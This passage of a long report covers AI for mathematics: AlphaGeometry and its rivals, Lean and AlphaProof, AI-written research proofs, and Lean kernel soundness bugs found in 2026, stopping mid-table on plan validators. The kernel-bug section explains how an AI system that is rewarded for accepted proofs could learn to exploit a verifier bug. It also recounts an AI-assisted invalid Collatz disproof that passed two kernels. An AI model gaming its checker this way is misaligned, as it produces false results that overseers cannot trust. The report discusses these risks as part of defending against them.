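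Variety matters within a single model too. A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of each token. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most probable token, so it gives a single fixed answer, called greedy. Chervonyi and colleagues tested their models without tree search on 26 IMO problems that require auxiliary constructions. The greedy answers solved 2. With 32 samples per problem at temperature 1, the models solved 9. Lower temperatures produced too many repeated proposals, and higher ones produced more text that broke the grammar. The complete system, which searches over several rounds, solves all 26.

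### Telling the model what the engine knows

In AlphaGeometry2, the model receives a summary of the engine's work before it proposes a point. The summary, which Chervonyi and colleagues call the analysis string, is based on three sets of facts:

| Set | Facts it contains |
|---|---|
| S₁ | Those DDAR can derive from the premises |
| S₂ | Those DDAR can derive from the premises if it also assumes the goal |
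| S₃ | Those that are true in the numerical diagram |

S₁ is part of S₂, and S₂ is part of S₃. The program gives the model S₁, then the facts that S₂ adds, then the facts that S₃ adds. The second group contains consequences of the goal that DDAR can't yet prove. Some may be useful intermediate steps, like those a person might find by working backwards from a conclusion. The third group contains facts that appear to be true but that DDAR can't deduce even when it assumes the goal, so a new point might connect them to the rest.

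The unproved facts in S₂ and S₃ go only to the language model, which uses them to choose a construction. DDAR must still prove the theorem from the premises and the added points. A proof that used S₂ would be circular, and one that used S₃ would rely on measurements from a single drawing. A misleading hint may lead the model to suggest a useless point, but it can't introduce a false step.

### Several searches that share facts

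AlphaGeometry2 also runs several beam searches at the same time, each with more than one language model. One search works like the original and adds a single point at each step. Another lets the model add any number of points at once. A third makes the proposals more varied by supplying the first part of the construction, such as a requirement that the new point form equal lengths or lie on a circle with other points, and having the model complete it. Some searches keep 512 figures per round for 4 rounds, while others keep 64 per round for 10 rounds.

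The searches share facts through a database. When DDAR fails to reach the goal, it saves any facts it has proved about the original points, and every search can use them from then on. It leaves out facts that involve the added point, since the other searches may not have that point in their figures. In the altitude proof, for example, DDAR uses E to show that the angle from BD to BC equals the angle from AC to AD. This fact involves only A, B, C and D and remains true without E, so another search could use it without constructing E.

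In the original system, one branch could not use facts found in another. With the shared database, a point added by one search can contribute to the solution even if that search fails. All searches stop as soon as one reaches the goal.

Neither version of AlphaGeometry uses reinforcement learning, so finding a construction that solves a difficult problem does not make the language model more likely to suggest a similar one next time. Chervonyi and colleagues suggest that adding reinforcement learning and breaking problems into smaller parts might solve some of the remaining unsolved problems.

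## What the geometry results show about each part

AlphaGeometry's scores alone do not show whether the engine or the language model contributes more. Researchers have tried to measure each part's contribution by removing it or replacing it with something simpler.

### AlphaGeometry and simpler systems

Trinh and colleagues compiled a test of 30 problems from the IMO since 2000. They left out combinatorial geometry, and their formal language could express about three quarters of the remaining geometry problems. The table shows how many of the 30 each system solved.

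| System | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, writing whole proofs in prose | 0 |
| Deductive database | 7 |
| Deductive database with hand-written heuristics for adding points | 9 |
| Wu's method | 10 |
| DDAR | 14 |
| DDAR with points proposed by GPT-4 | 15 |
| DDAR with hand-written heuristics | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

If partial marks count as fractions of a problem, the average IMO contestant would have solved 15.2 of these problems and the average gold medalist 25.9.

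DDAR alone solved 14 problems, seven of which required the algebraic module. The points the language model added account for the other 11 of AlphaGeometry's 25. Hand-written heuristics can also add points, and DDAR solved 18 problems with them, so the language model's advantage over this older method was only seven problems. Trinh and colleagues ran the heuristics in 250 parallel processes for an hour and a half to match AlphaGeometry's computing resources.

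The same heuristics added two problems to the deductive database's score and four to DDAR's, so the same constructions may help a stronger engine more.

Counting every problem equally may understate the language model's contribution. Among the problems that AlphaGeometry solved, human contestants scored lowest on problem 6 from 2000, problem 3 from 2015 and problem 6 from 2019. All three needed the language model to add points to the diagram, and they had AlphaGeometry's longest proofs.

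GPT-4's constructions helped DDAR solve only one more problem, although GPT-4 had detailed instructions and examples of the formal language. AlphaGeometry's much smaller model had learned from millions of DDAR's proofs. When Trinh and colleagues skipped the first stage of that training, in which most proofs contain only deductions, AlphaGeometry solved 21 problems. When they skipped the second stage, which concentrates on constructions, it solved 23. They conclude that learning what DDAR can deduce helps the model choose which points to construct.

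Trinh and colleagues also asked the coach of the US IMO team to grade four of AlphaGeometry's proofs, which solved both geometry problems from 2000 and both from 2015. The coach recommended full marks, which would have given AlphaGeometry 14 of 42 points in each year, enough for a medal. The faulty proof mentioned in the previous section was for a different problem, the first from 2020. According to *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, the ninth step of that proof assumes, without proving it, that three points lie on one line. The paper therefore gives AlphaGeometry a score of 24.

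### Less data, less search and easier problems

AlphaGeometry still solved 21 problems when its model was trained on only 20% of the data. It also solved 21 when the search kept 8 figures per round instead of 512, and when it kept all 512 but stopped after 2 rounds instead of 16. Most of the model's contribution therefore needed only a small part of the training data or search, and using the full amounts added four more problems.

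On an easier set of 231 problems, including textbook exercises and well-known theorems, AlphaGeometry solved 98.7%, DDAR with hand-written heuristics solved 92.2%, and Wu's method solved 75%. *Euclid-Omni* (Li, Bi and colleagues, 2026) reports that DDAR alone solved 198, or 86%. It was therefore enough for nearly nine tenths of the problems AlphaGeometry solved in this set, compared with a little over half in the IMO set.

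### AlphaGeometry2

Chervonyi and colleagues tested AlphaGeometry2 on all 45 geometry problems from the IMO contests of 2000 to 2024, splitting some into parts to make 50 problems. AlphaGeometry2 solved 42, the original system 27, and AlphaGeometry2's engine alone 16. The average gold medalist's score on this set is 40.9.

Much of the improvement came from the new formal language, which can express 44 of the 50 problems, up from 33. At least 9 of the 15 additional problems solved could therefore not be expressed in the original language. Among the problems each system could express, the original solved 82% and AlphaGeometry2 solved 95%. AlphaGeometry2 failed on problem 6 from both 2018 and 2023, which people normally solve with techniques that its engine lacks.

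The model needed surprisingly little training to be useful. After 250 training steps, or about 200 million tokens, a single model with the original type of search solved 27 problems, 11 more than the engine alone. AlphaGeometry2 solved 38 in a configuration that Chervonyi and colleagues describe as having the original system's setup. This suggests that the full system's extra models and searches accounted for only the last few problems solved.

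AlphaGeometry2 did worse on harder problems. Chervonyi and colleagues tested it on 29 problems from the ends of the 2002 to 2022 IMO shortlists, which are ordered by increasing difficulty. They chose problems that had never appeared at an IMO and that the system's formal language could express. Formalizing them produced 30 problems, of which AlphaGeometry2 solved 20.

### An algebraic method from 1978

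The first challenge to the language model's importance came within months of AlphaGeometry's publication. In *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) reran Wu's method, which turns a geometry problem into polynomial equations. It solved 15 of the 30 IMO problems, compared with the 10 that Trinh and colleagues had reported, even though 4 could not be entered into the software. Running on an ordinary laptop, it solved 14 problems within five seconds each and the other in three minutes. It ran out of memory within five minutes on the problems it failed to solve.

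Wu's method and DDAR together solved 21 problems without a language model or auxiliary points. Combining Wu's method with AlphaGeometry solved 27, because Wu's method proved two problems that AlphaGeometry had missed.

Wu's method added seven problems to DDAR's 14. AlphaGeometry had missed two of the seven, and the other five were among the 11 it had solved with the language model's help. DDAR needed the model's points to complete proofs for those five, but Wu's method could establish the theorems without them. Unlike AlphaGeometry, though, Wu's method does not produce proofs that a person could easily follow.

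### Choosing points without a neural network

HAGeo, which replaces the language model with heuristics and random choices, is a more direct challenge. The older heuristics add points according to fixed templates, but HAGeo uses the diagram's coordinates to look for points with an unexpected property, such as one where three lines meet or a segment's midpoint that lies on an existing circle. It picks a candidate at random, repeats this for six rounds, and runs its engine on the resulting figure.

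HAGeo solved 28 of the 30 IMO problems with up to 4,096 such attempts per problem. It ran for up to an hour and a half on a machine with 64 processor cores and no graphics processor. An IMO gold medalist checked the proofs. Even with purely random constructions, the same engine solved 25.

The same paper introduces a harder set of 409 competition problems, which users of a mathematics platform rated for difficulty from 1 to 7. The next table shows the percentage that HAGeo and the random method each solved with 2,048 attempts, roughly as many engine runs as AlphaGeometry had.

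| Difficulty | Problems | AlphaGeometry | Random points | HAGeo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 161 | 73.3 | 78.9 | 87.6 |
| 3 to 4 | 112 | 39.3 | 55.4 | 77.7 |
| 4 to 5 | 71 | 18.3 | 18.3 | 40.8 |
| 5 to 6 | 43 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 11.6 |
| 6 to 7 | 22 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.5 |
| All | 409 | 43.3 | 49.9 | 64.3 |

These results do not show that random points are better than the language model's points, because the engines and search settings also differed. HAGeo's engine was 24 times faster than AlphaGeometry's on the IMO problems, and it can handle two names for the same point. AlphaGeometry also kept only 16 figures per round, instead of the 512 in its original tests, so that it could finish on the same machine. The comparison between HAGeo and random points is more informative because both used the same engine, so HAGeo's advantage must come from choosing better points.

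Zhu and colleagues made the missing comparison by testing GenesisGeo with a language model and with a heuristic like HAGeo's, using the same engine for both. They tested it on the 30 IMO problems, another collection of 95 IMO problems, and all but five of the set of 409.

| GenesisGeo's engine with | 30 IMO problems | 95 IMO problems | Set of 409 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added points | 16 | 2 | 103 |
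| Heuristic points, up to 8,192 attempts | 26 | 59 | 270 |
| A model that reads only text | 28 | 59 | 270 |
| A model that also sees the diagram | 29 | 63 | 278 |

Adding points was essential, especially in the collection of 95 problems, where the engine alone solved only two. But the text-only model did no better than the heuristics on the two larger sets, and the model that also saw the diagram solved only a few more. Zhu and colleagues caution that the search budgets are not directly comparable, because the heuristics make separate attempts while the models build a tree of constructions.

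Changing the engine made a larger difference than switching between the heuristics and GenesisGeo's best model, which changed the number of problems solved by 8. With the same heuristics and number of attempts, AlphaGeometry2's engine solved 231 of the 409 problems, Newclid's solved 249 and GenesisGeo's solved 270, a range of 39.

Small differences between papers mean little, however. Zhu and colleagues report that the original AlphaGeometry solved 112 problems in this set, while the HAGeo paper reports that it solved 177, even with a much narrower search. The two groups might have translated the problems differently or set different time limits, but neither paper resolves the discrepancy.

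### Systems in which the model adds more

TongGeometry provides better evidence for the value of a trained model. In *Proposing and solving olympiad geometry with guided tree search*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024) trained one language model to propose constructions and another to estimate how many more steps a proof would need. The search can favor figures that appear close to a solution, whereas the original AlphaGeometry ranks figures only by how probable their constructions are. The next table gives the results on the 30 IMO problems and on 225 problems from various olympiads.

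| System | 30 IMO problems | 225 olympiad problems |
|---|---|---|
| DDAR | 14 | 74 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 | 102 |
| TongGeometry's engine alone | 18 | 101 |
| TongGeometry without the second model | 28 | 177 |
| TongGeometry | 30 | 183 |

On the larger set, TongGeometry's engine alone solved almost as many problems as the full AlphaGeometry system. The language models solved another 82, so the engine accounts for 55% of TongGeometry's solutions, compared with 73% for AlphaGeometry. The second model added only a few solutions, although these included two of the hardest problems in the IMO set.

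Zhang and colleagues did not test TongGeometry's engine with heuristics like HAGeo's, so some of the 82 might not need a trained model. The 225 problems also came from the collection whose statistics guided how TongGeometry's training data was generated. None of the problems appeared in that data, but they probably resemble it more closely than an independent set would.

TongGeometry also needs less hardware than AlphaGeometry. It solved each of the 30 IMO problems within 38 minutes on a machine with 32 processor cores and one consumer graphics card. Zhang and colleagues estimate that AlphaGeometry would need 246 cores and four graphics processors to finish in under 90 minutes.

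Euclid-Omni, published in August 2026, shows again that a model benefits from training with its engine. The engine, Euclidea, has rules based on Euclid's *Elements* and can also solve calculation problems. Euclidea alone solved 16 of the 30 IMO problems. It solved 17 with points from GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Flash, general models that Li and colleagues had instructed but not trained, and 22 with points from a 7-billion-parameter model they had trained on 100,000 synthetic problems. The scores on the 231 easier problems were 207, 213 and 223, in the same order. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash were no longer leading models by then, so a newer general model might do better without special training.

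Li and colleagues also tested Euclidea without its algebraic system and then without its deductive database. It solved none of the 30 problems in either case. This dependence is partly by design, because Euclidea treats even a statement that two angles are equal as an equation.

### A model that also proposes intermediate claims

InternGeometry, which gives its language model a larger role, has the highest score on the 50 IMO problems, with 44 solved. *Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that reasons in ordinary language and then sends the engine either a construction or a claim to prove. The engine reports whether the construction is possible or the claim provable, and the model uses the result to decide what to try next. A program condenses the earlier exchanges into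 a short record so that the model can continue for up to 200 steps.

The engine adds a claim to the known facts only after proving it. Zhao and colleagues found that the system solved far fewer problems when the model could add points but not propose claims. Trying claims apparently helps the model explore a figure.

InternGeometry also uses reinforcement learning, which Chervonyi and colleagues had suggested as a way to solve more problems. A step earns a reward only if the whole proof succeeds and the step was useful. A claim counts as useful if the engine proved it, and an added point counts as useful if the final proof used it. As the model improves, the training program generates problems that require longer proofs.

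InternGeometry solved both of the problems that AlphaGeometry2 could express but not prove. Reinforcement learning may not be the only reason, since InternGeometry's engine, an extension of Newclid, also has a larger library of theorems. Zhao and colleagues emphasize that they used only 13,000 training examples, compared with AlphaGeometry2's 300 million. But they started from a general model with 32 billion parameters that had already learned a lot of mathematics, while AlphaGeometry's model was trained from scratch. InternGeometry also had 256 attempts at each problem, with up to 51,200 steps in total.

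All these systems rely on an engine built for geometry, and most also use it to generate their training data. In their review *AI for Mathematics*, Ju and Dong (2026) attribute AlphaGeometry's success to its engine and training data. They warn that such systems may not work in other areas of mathematics without substantial changes.

### Whether the model could do without the engine

Chervonyi and colleagues' separate check of model-written steps, described in the previous section, addresses this question most directly. Each step received one of eight labels:

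| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Verified | DDAR derived the conclusion from the stated premises by the named rule, and the conclusion was true in the diagram |
| Unverified | The conclusion did not follow from those premises by that rule |
| Wrong grammar | The step broke the rules of the formal language |
| Theorem name error | The step named a rule that does not exist |
| Step reference error | The step cited an earlier step that does not exist |
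| Point not found | The step used a point that does not exist or has an invalid construction |
| Invalid auxiliary point | The construction of a new point was ungrammatical or geometrically impossible |
| Numerical error | DDAR failed because its calculations were numerically unstable |

An unverified step can still be true, for example if the model skipped an intermediate deduction, so Chervonyi and colleagues counted some unverified steps as valid. They averaged the results over all proofs, so the figures do not show how close any single proof came to being complete.

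A high share of valid steps is also weaker evidence than it may seem. The check takes each step's premises as given, so a step can pass even if it relies on an earlier statement that the model never proved. The models could write many steps without running the engine, but they had learned to do so from proofs that DDAR generated.

Chervonyi and colleagues think language models could eventually do without engines, but they write that until models run faster and stop hallucinating, "the tools will stay essential for math applications". Later general-purpose models have written complete olympiad proofs in prose, which partly supports their view, but the qualification about speed and hallucination still applies to how these systems search and how far one can trust their results. AlphaGeometry2's engine can work out the consequences of a new point in a few seconds, which makes it practical to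 test thousands of figures. A model that wrote every deduction itself would have to generate a long proof for each figure, and someone would still need to check the proof it returned.

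## Proof assistants as checkers for general mathematics

A proof assistant is software that checks every step of a proof that a person or a language model has written as code. Unlike AlphaGeometry's engine, it can check proofs from almost any field of mathematics. The most widely used is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura began developing at Microsoft in 2013 to prove that computer programs are correct.

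Lean's checker only verifies a finished proof, so the generator has to supply the whole argument, including the routine steps that DDAR derives in AlphaGeometry.

### Statements as types, proofs as terms

Programming languages give every value a type, such as "whole number" or "text", and a type checker rejects a program that puts text where a number belongs. Lean extends this idea to mathematics by treating each statement as a type and a proof of it as a term, or value, of that type. To check a proof, Lean works out the term's type and compares it with the statement.

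Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, give the example that "P and Q" implies "Q and P". Written out in full, the theorem and its proof take two lines:

```
theorem swap : ∀ P Q : Prop, P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P :=
  fun P Q ⟨hp, hq⟩ => ⟨hq, hp⟩
```

The first line is the statement. `Prop` is the type of all statements, ∧ means "and", and → means "implies". The second line is the proof. In Lean, a proof that one statement implies another is a function that turns any proof of the first into a proof of the second. This function takes a proof of P ∧ Q, which is a pair containing a proof `hp` of P and a proof `hq` of Q. It returns the two proofs in the opposite order, as a pair of type Q ∧ P, which the statement requires. Without the swap, the pair would have type P ∧ Q and Lean would reject the proof.

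People rarely write long proofs this way. They use tactics, which are commands that transform the current goal into simpler ones. The tactics `intro P Q h; simp [h]` prove the same theorem by naming the assumption `h` and using it to simplify the goal until nothing remains. Some tactics search for a proof, as `linarith` does in linear arithmetic, but every tactic has to produce a term.

A small program called the kernel checks the finished proof. It computes the type of the complete term from the types of its parts and accepts the proof only if that type matches the statement. A faulty tactic may fail to find a proof, but it can't make a false theorem pass, because the kernel checks whatever term the tactic produces. For the same reason, readers don't need to trust the author. Because the kernel doesn't process the author's prose, it can't be misled by a persuasive but invalid argument, as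 an LLM judge can.

An author could still leave a gap by writing `sorry` in place of a proof or by declaring a new axiom, which could be the theorem itself. Lean can list every axiom a proof depends on, so readers can look for such gaps. Ordinary mathematics needs at most three axioms, all built into Lean: equivalent statements are equal, one can choose an element of any nonempty type, and related elements become equal when grouped into a quotient. Readers must also confirm that the formal statement matches the author's claim, which the kernel can't check.

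Most proofs also cite Mathlib, a large shared library of definitions and theorems, so their authors don't have to begin from the axioms.

### How AlphaProof searches

AlphaProof, the system that Hubert and colleagues built at Google DeepMind, searches for Lean proofs one tactic at a time. A neural network with 3 billion parameters takes the current assumptions and goals, proposes several tactics, and estimates how many more steps the proof needs. Lean runs each tactic, and AlphaProof discards those that fail and continues the search from the results of the others. The design is based on AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program that searches through possible moves in chess and Go in a similar way.

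From a position s, the search picks the tactic a with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c(s) · π(a | s)^(1/τ) · √N(s) / (N(s, a) + 1)

N(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried tactic a from s, and N(s) is the total for all tactics at s. π(a | s) is the probability the network gives the tactic, and c(s) and τ control how widely the search explores. Q(s, a) equals γ^(n−1), where n is the estimated number of steps left and γ is a number below 1, so Q is 1 when one step should be enough and falls as n grows. The other term raises the score of tactics that the network gives a high probability but the search has seldom tried.

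Some tactics split a goal into parts that all need proofs, such as P and Q for the goal P ∧ Q. AlphaProof prioritizes the part that looks hardest, since proving the easier parts is useless if the hardest one can't be proved.

### Training with Lean as the judge

AlphaProof's network first trained on computer code and mathematical text, then learned to imitate about 300,000 steps from human-written proofs in Mathlib. Most of its skill came from reinforcement learning, in which AlphaProof attempted problems and learned from the proofs it found. This required far more formal problems than people had written, so Hubert and colleagues trained a version of Gemini to translate about a million problems into Lean, often in several ways, which produced about 80 million formal statements. Some translations were wrong, but AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove the resulting statements.

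Only proofs and disproofs that Lean had verified went into the training data. As long as the kernel is sound, a model trained this way can't learn to produce wrong answers that earn a reward, the most damaging failure in the experiments with faulty checkers. AlphaProof also loses one point for every tactic it uses, so it learns to prefer short proofs.

For a very hard problem, AlphaProof trains again for that problem alone. Gemini generates hundreds of thousands of variants, such as special cases, generalizations and possible intermediate steps. AlphaProof tries to prove or disprove each variant and learns from its successes before returning to the original problem. The next table shows the percentage of problems it solved with increasing computation. A TPU is Google's AI chip, and the Putnam is a competition for undergraduates.

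| Average computation per problem | 258 past IMO problems | 189 Putnam problems |
|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU minutes, search only | 33.2 | 27.9 |
| 12 TPU hours, search only | 43.7 | 39.4 |
| 50 TPU days, with extra training | 53.9 | 45.5 |
| 500 TPU days, with extra training | 58.3 | 56.1 |

The IMO set excludes geometry. With the most computation, AlphaProof solved 75.7% of the number theory problems and 72.6% of the algebra problems, but only 20.3% of the combinatorics problems.

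### The 2024 olympiad

Google DeepMind stopped training AlphaProof before the 2024 IMO problems came out. Experts then translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand. Four of these problems ask for an answer as well as a proof, such as finding all functions with a given property. For each of the four, Gemini 1.5 Pro generated 500 candidate answers. AlphaProof tried to disprove every candidate with a search of up to 10 minutes. It eliminated 99% of the wrong candidates for problem 1 and 98% for problem 2, but only 7% for problem 6.

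AlphaProof proved problems 1, 2 and 6, after two or three days of extra training for each, but solved neither of the combinatorics problems. Only five contestants had solved problem 6. The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers gave all three proofs full marks. Together with AlphaGeometry2's solution to problem 4, the proofs brought the total to 28 of 42 points, one point short of a gold medal.

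AlphaProof did not attempt problem 4 because Mathlib lacked parts of elementary geometry, including incircles and congruence, which made many olympiad geometry problems impractical even to state in Lean. Lean's logic is general enough for such geometry, but someone has to write the definitions and basic theorems first. AlphaGeometry2 already had a language and engine suited to these problems.

Hubert and colleagues also had to keep AlphaProof's shortcuts out of its finished proofs. To work on one goal at a time, the search temporarily closes the others with a private axiom that can prove anything. A proof that still used this axiom would establish nothing, so AlphaProof runs standard Lean on every finished proof and confirms that it depends only on the three built-in axioms.

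### From competition problems to research

In the past, few mathematicians checked new research in a proof assistant, because writing the code took too long. Cook's *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* quotes a 2005 estimate by Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk that formalizing one page of an undergraduate textbook took about one working week. Large projects depended on teams of volunteers. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that language models now write the Lean code. Around the beginning of September 2026, Anthropic formalized the whole proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but the formalization attracted little attention.

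OpenAI published a set of new results with Lean proofs that summer. It had given an unreleased model ten problems that had seen no progress on the main question for at least a decade. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, reports that OpenAI put the cost of each solution below $2,000 but did not disclose how many other problems the model had failed to solve at that price.

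The Lean proofs made the results much easier to check. The solutions fill 249 pages, but according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, OpenAI also supplied a list of twelve main results, with the name, file and axioms of each formal theorem. A mathematician who wants to know what OpenAI proved can read the twelve statements and rely on Lean to check the proofs. In May, when an OpenAI model solved a problem Paul Erdős posed in 1946, the company had to send the proof privately to mathematicians, who checked it themselves.

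On September 8, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize. OpenAI released a Lean proof alongside a 166-page paper. OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to develop the solution, and formalizing and verifying it took another 17, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

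Cook estimates that people would have needed 132,800 hours to formalize the paper, based on a guess that a research page takes 20 times as long as a textbook page. Those are hours of human labor, which aren't directly comparable to elapsed time, especially since OpenAI reportedly had 10,000 AI systems working on the problem in parallel. Still, the formal proof was ready on the day of the announcement, and a project of this size would once have taken a team years.

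The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who were working on closely related questions, announced three results with Lean proofs. Buckmaster held back a fourth because Lean had not finished verifying it. On the blog Computational Complexity, Lance Fortnow writes that researchers had begun to use Lean as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before writing a readable explanation of it.

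### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI gave roughly 4,000 problems to an unreleased model, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, and on October 6 it released 722 manuscripts covering 372 groups of related results. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports, citing OpenAI's repository, that about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs. OpenAI warned that some of the results without Lean proofs might contain errors.

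OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. A sign error had invalidated the central argument of one and a construction used in the other two. OpenAI also revised 14 more, in some cases to repair a proof or correct a claim, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

News reports of the withdrawals don't say whether any of the three manuscripts had Lean code. Their main results probably weren't verified in Lean, because a verified result would still hold despite the sign error, and OpenAI could have corrected the written argument instead of withdrawing the paper. But a manuscript might have had Lean code for only some of its claims, or for a statement that differed from the one in the text.

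Mathematicians were mostly concerned about the results that Lean had not checked. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expected most of them to be correct or fixable, but thought some would contain errors, possibly serious ones. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thought OpenAI should have released the Lean-verified manuscripts first. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his own area, number theory, and found seven of them relevant. Only one of those seven had a Lean proof.

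### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that certain zeros of the zeta function all lie on one line. The positions of these zeros determine how the prime numbers are distributed. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof found with the company's model Claude. The release consisted of a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean, with no conventional paper. *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mint, 2026) reports that the communities that develop Lean and Mathlib certified both the statement and the proof as correct the next day.

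No one could have certified a proof of this length so quickly by reading it. Alpöge did not yet understand all of it. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt, who called the proof extremely likely to be correct but said that no human understood it yet. Mathematicians still have to work out its ideas, because Lean can confirm only that the theorem is true. Lean's check also doesn't show whether a theorem is worth proving. In Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*, the mathematician Alex Kontorovich points out that Lean will also certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35.

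### Two kernel bugs in July 2026

When people accept a proof that nobody has read, they rely on the kernel, which is a program and can contain bugs. The most serious are soundness bugs, which make the kernel accept invalid proofs. A single soundness bug may allow a proof of a contradiction, from which any statement follows.

Lean's developers fixed two soundness bugs in July 2026. Patrick Hulin discovered the first with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Lean's release notes (2026) for version 4.32.1, dated July 22. A Lean file can contain programs as well as proofs, and a malicious program could use the bug to get any theorem accepted, but only if it ran in the same process as the kernel. Such a program already had cruder ways to get a bad proof accepted, so the bug did not create a new kind of attack.

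The second bug was more serious. The Collatz conjecture says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd. On July 25, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted disproof in Lean. The disproof was invalid, but Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug, and the developers had a fix within an hour.

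*Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, by skybrian, quotes much of the explanation de Moura published on August 1. When the kernel processed certain complicated type definitions, it left one part unchecked, so an invalid expression there could go unnoticed. De Moura attributes this to a mistake in the program, not a flaw in Lean's logic. Someone writing an ordinary proof would not have run into the bug, because an earlier stage of Lean checks the same part and reports the error, but the false proof bypassed that stage.

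Nanoda checked the part that the official kernel missed, but the version used had an unrelated bug, which Jeremy Chen had reported and Bailey's project had fixed about a week before. The disproof passed both kernels because it contained an expression that the official kernel never examined and the old version of nanoda wrongly accepted. Kumar believed the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix to Lean, suggested that models had become capable enough to find such bugs.

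Bugs in a proof assistant's kernel matter more for AI-written proofs than for human ones. A mathematician's honest mistake is very unlikely to be one that the kernel overlooks. But an AI system that tries many approaches until Lean accepts one may find such a bug, and if training rewards every accepted proof, the model may learn to exploit it.

Machine Logic's blog post about the Collatz case, *Why is it all in the kernel?*, acknowledges soundness bugs in many other proof assistants, including Isabelle, one of Lean's main alternatives. Lean's developers tightened the kernel's checks on type definitions again in version 4.33.1, released on August 21.

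A proof can also look valid because of a bug outside the kernel. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in September 2026, describes a false proof that Lean's editor displayed with check marks because of a faulty low-level function for handling text. An editor's check marks are therefore weaker evidence than a separate run of the kernel on the finished proof.

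### Separate processes and independent kernels

Keeping the kernel small limits how much code people have to trust and inspect. But the kernel must handle every feature of Lean's logic, including the type definitions involved in the Collatz case, so parts of it can still be complicated.

Checking a proof in a separate process protects the kernel from malicious code. Lean's developers recommend a tool called comparator for proofs whose authors may be dishonest. It works from an exported copy of the proof, which contains only data and can't run commands. It also compares the theorem with a statement that the reader supplies, and checks the axioms. The first July bug did not affect comparator, because the malicious program would no longer have been running alongside the kernel. Lean's notes (2026) for version 4.32.2 confirm that the second bug did. The invalid expression was part of the proof,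 so it remained in the exported copy.

An independent kernel can catch such errors only if it doesn't share the bug. Another checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its developers had copied the method for handling these definitions, while nanoda's developers had written their own. A current version of nanoda would have rejected the Collatz disproof, so de Moura concludes that independent kernels still work as a defense, as long as users keep all of them up to date.

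Developers can find some bugs in advance by running every kernel on the same collection of valid and invalid proofs. Lean's shared test suite includes many small tests, each aimed at a particular rule, and also all of Mathlib and the Navier–Stokes proof. Lean's *Checker "kiota"* reports the results for one new kernel. Kiota gave 242 right verdicts and no wrong ones. It accepted Mathlib after about 37 minutes, but returned no verdict on five tests, including the Navier–Stokes proof. The tests cover only errors that someone has thought of, so a kernel that passes the suite may still be unsound.

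According to the statement from the Lean and Mathlib communities, some developers have formally proved that their checkers, con-leche and con-ron, are sound, meaning that they can't accept an incorrect proof. This should rule out programming mistakes like those of July, but users still have to trust the software that checked the soundness proofs and the computer that runs the checker.

### Checking the Riemann proof

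The proof of the Riemann hypothesis went through all these checks. Sutherland compiled all 175,187 files without errors and found that the main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. An independent rebuild on an offline computer reproduced the 61.5-billion-byte exported proof exactly, which confirmed that the checkers had been run on the proof Alpöge published.

According to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*, Nanoda accepted the exported proof in just under 28 minutes and con-leche in a little over 3. Lean4lean also accepted every file, but five passed only after Sutherland raised its step limit. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors.

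Sutherland also confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved was the Riemann hypothesis as Mathlib defines it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) described that formal statement more than a year before the proof, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have worded it to make the theorem easier to prove.

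## Solvers, plan validators and program verifiers

People often ask language models for something other than a proof, such as a travel plan, an answer about a company's rules or a computer program. Each has its own kind of symbolic checker.

### Checking a plan one action at a time

A plan validator checks whether a proposed plan reaches its goal. VAL, which dates from 2004, does this for plans in PDDL, the planning language described in the first section. It keeps a list of the facts that are true at each point in the plan. Before each action, it checks that all the action's preconditions are on the list. If they are, it removes the facts the action makes false and adds those it makes true. After the last action, it checks whether the goal is on the list.

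Suppose block C is on block A, blocks A and B are on the table, and a robot's hand is empty. The goal is to have A on B, and a model proposes three actions.

| Action | Preconditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
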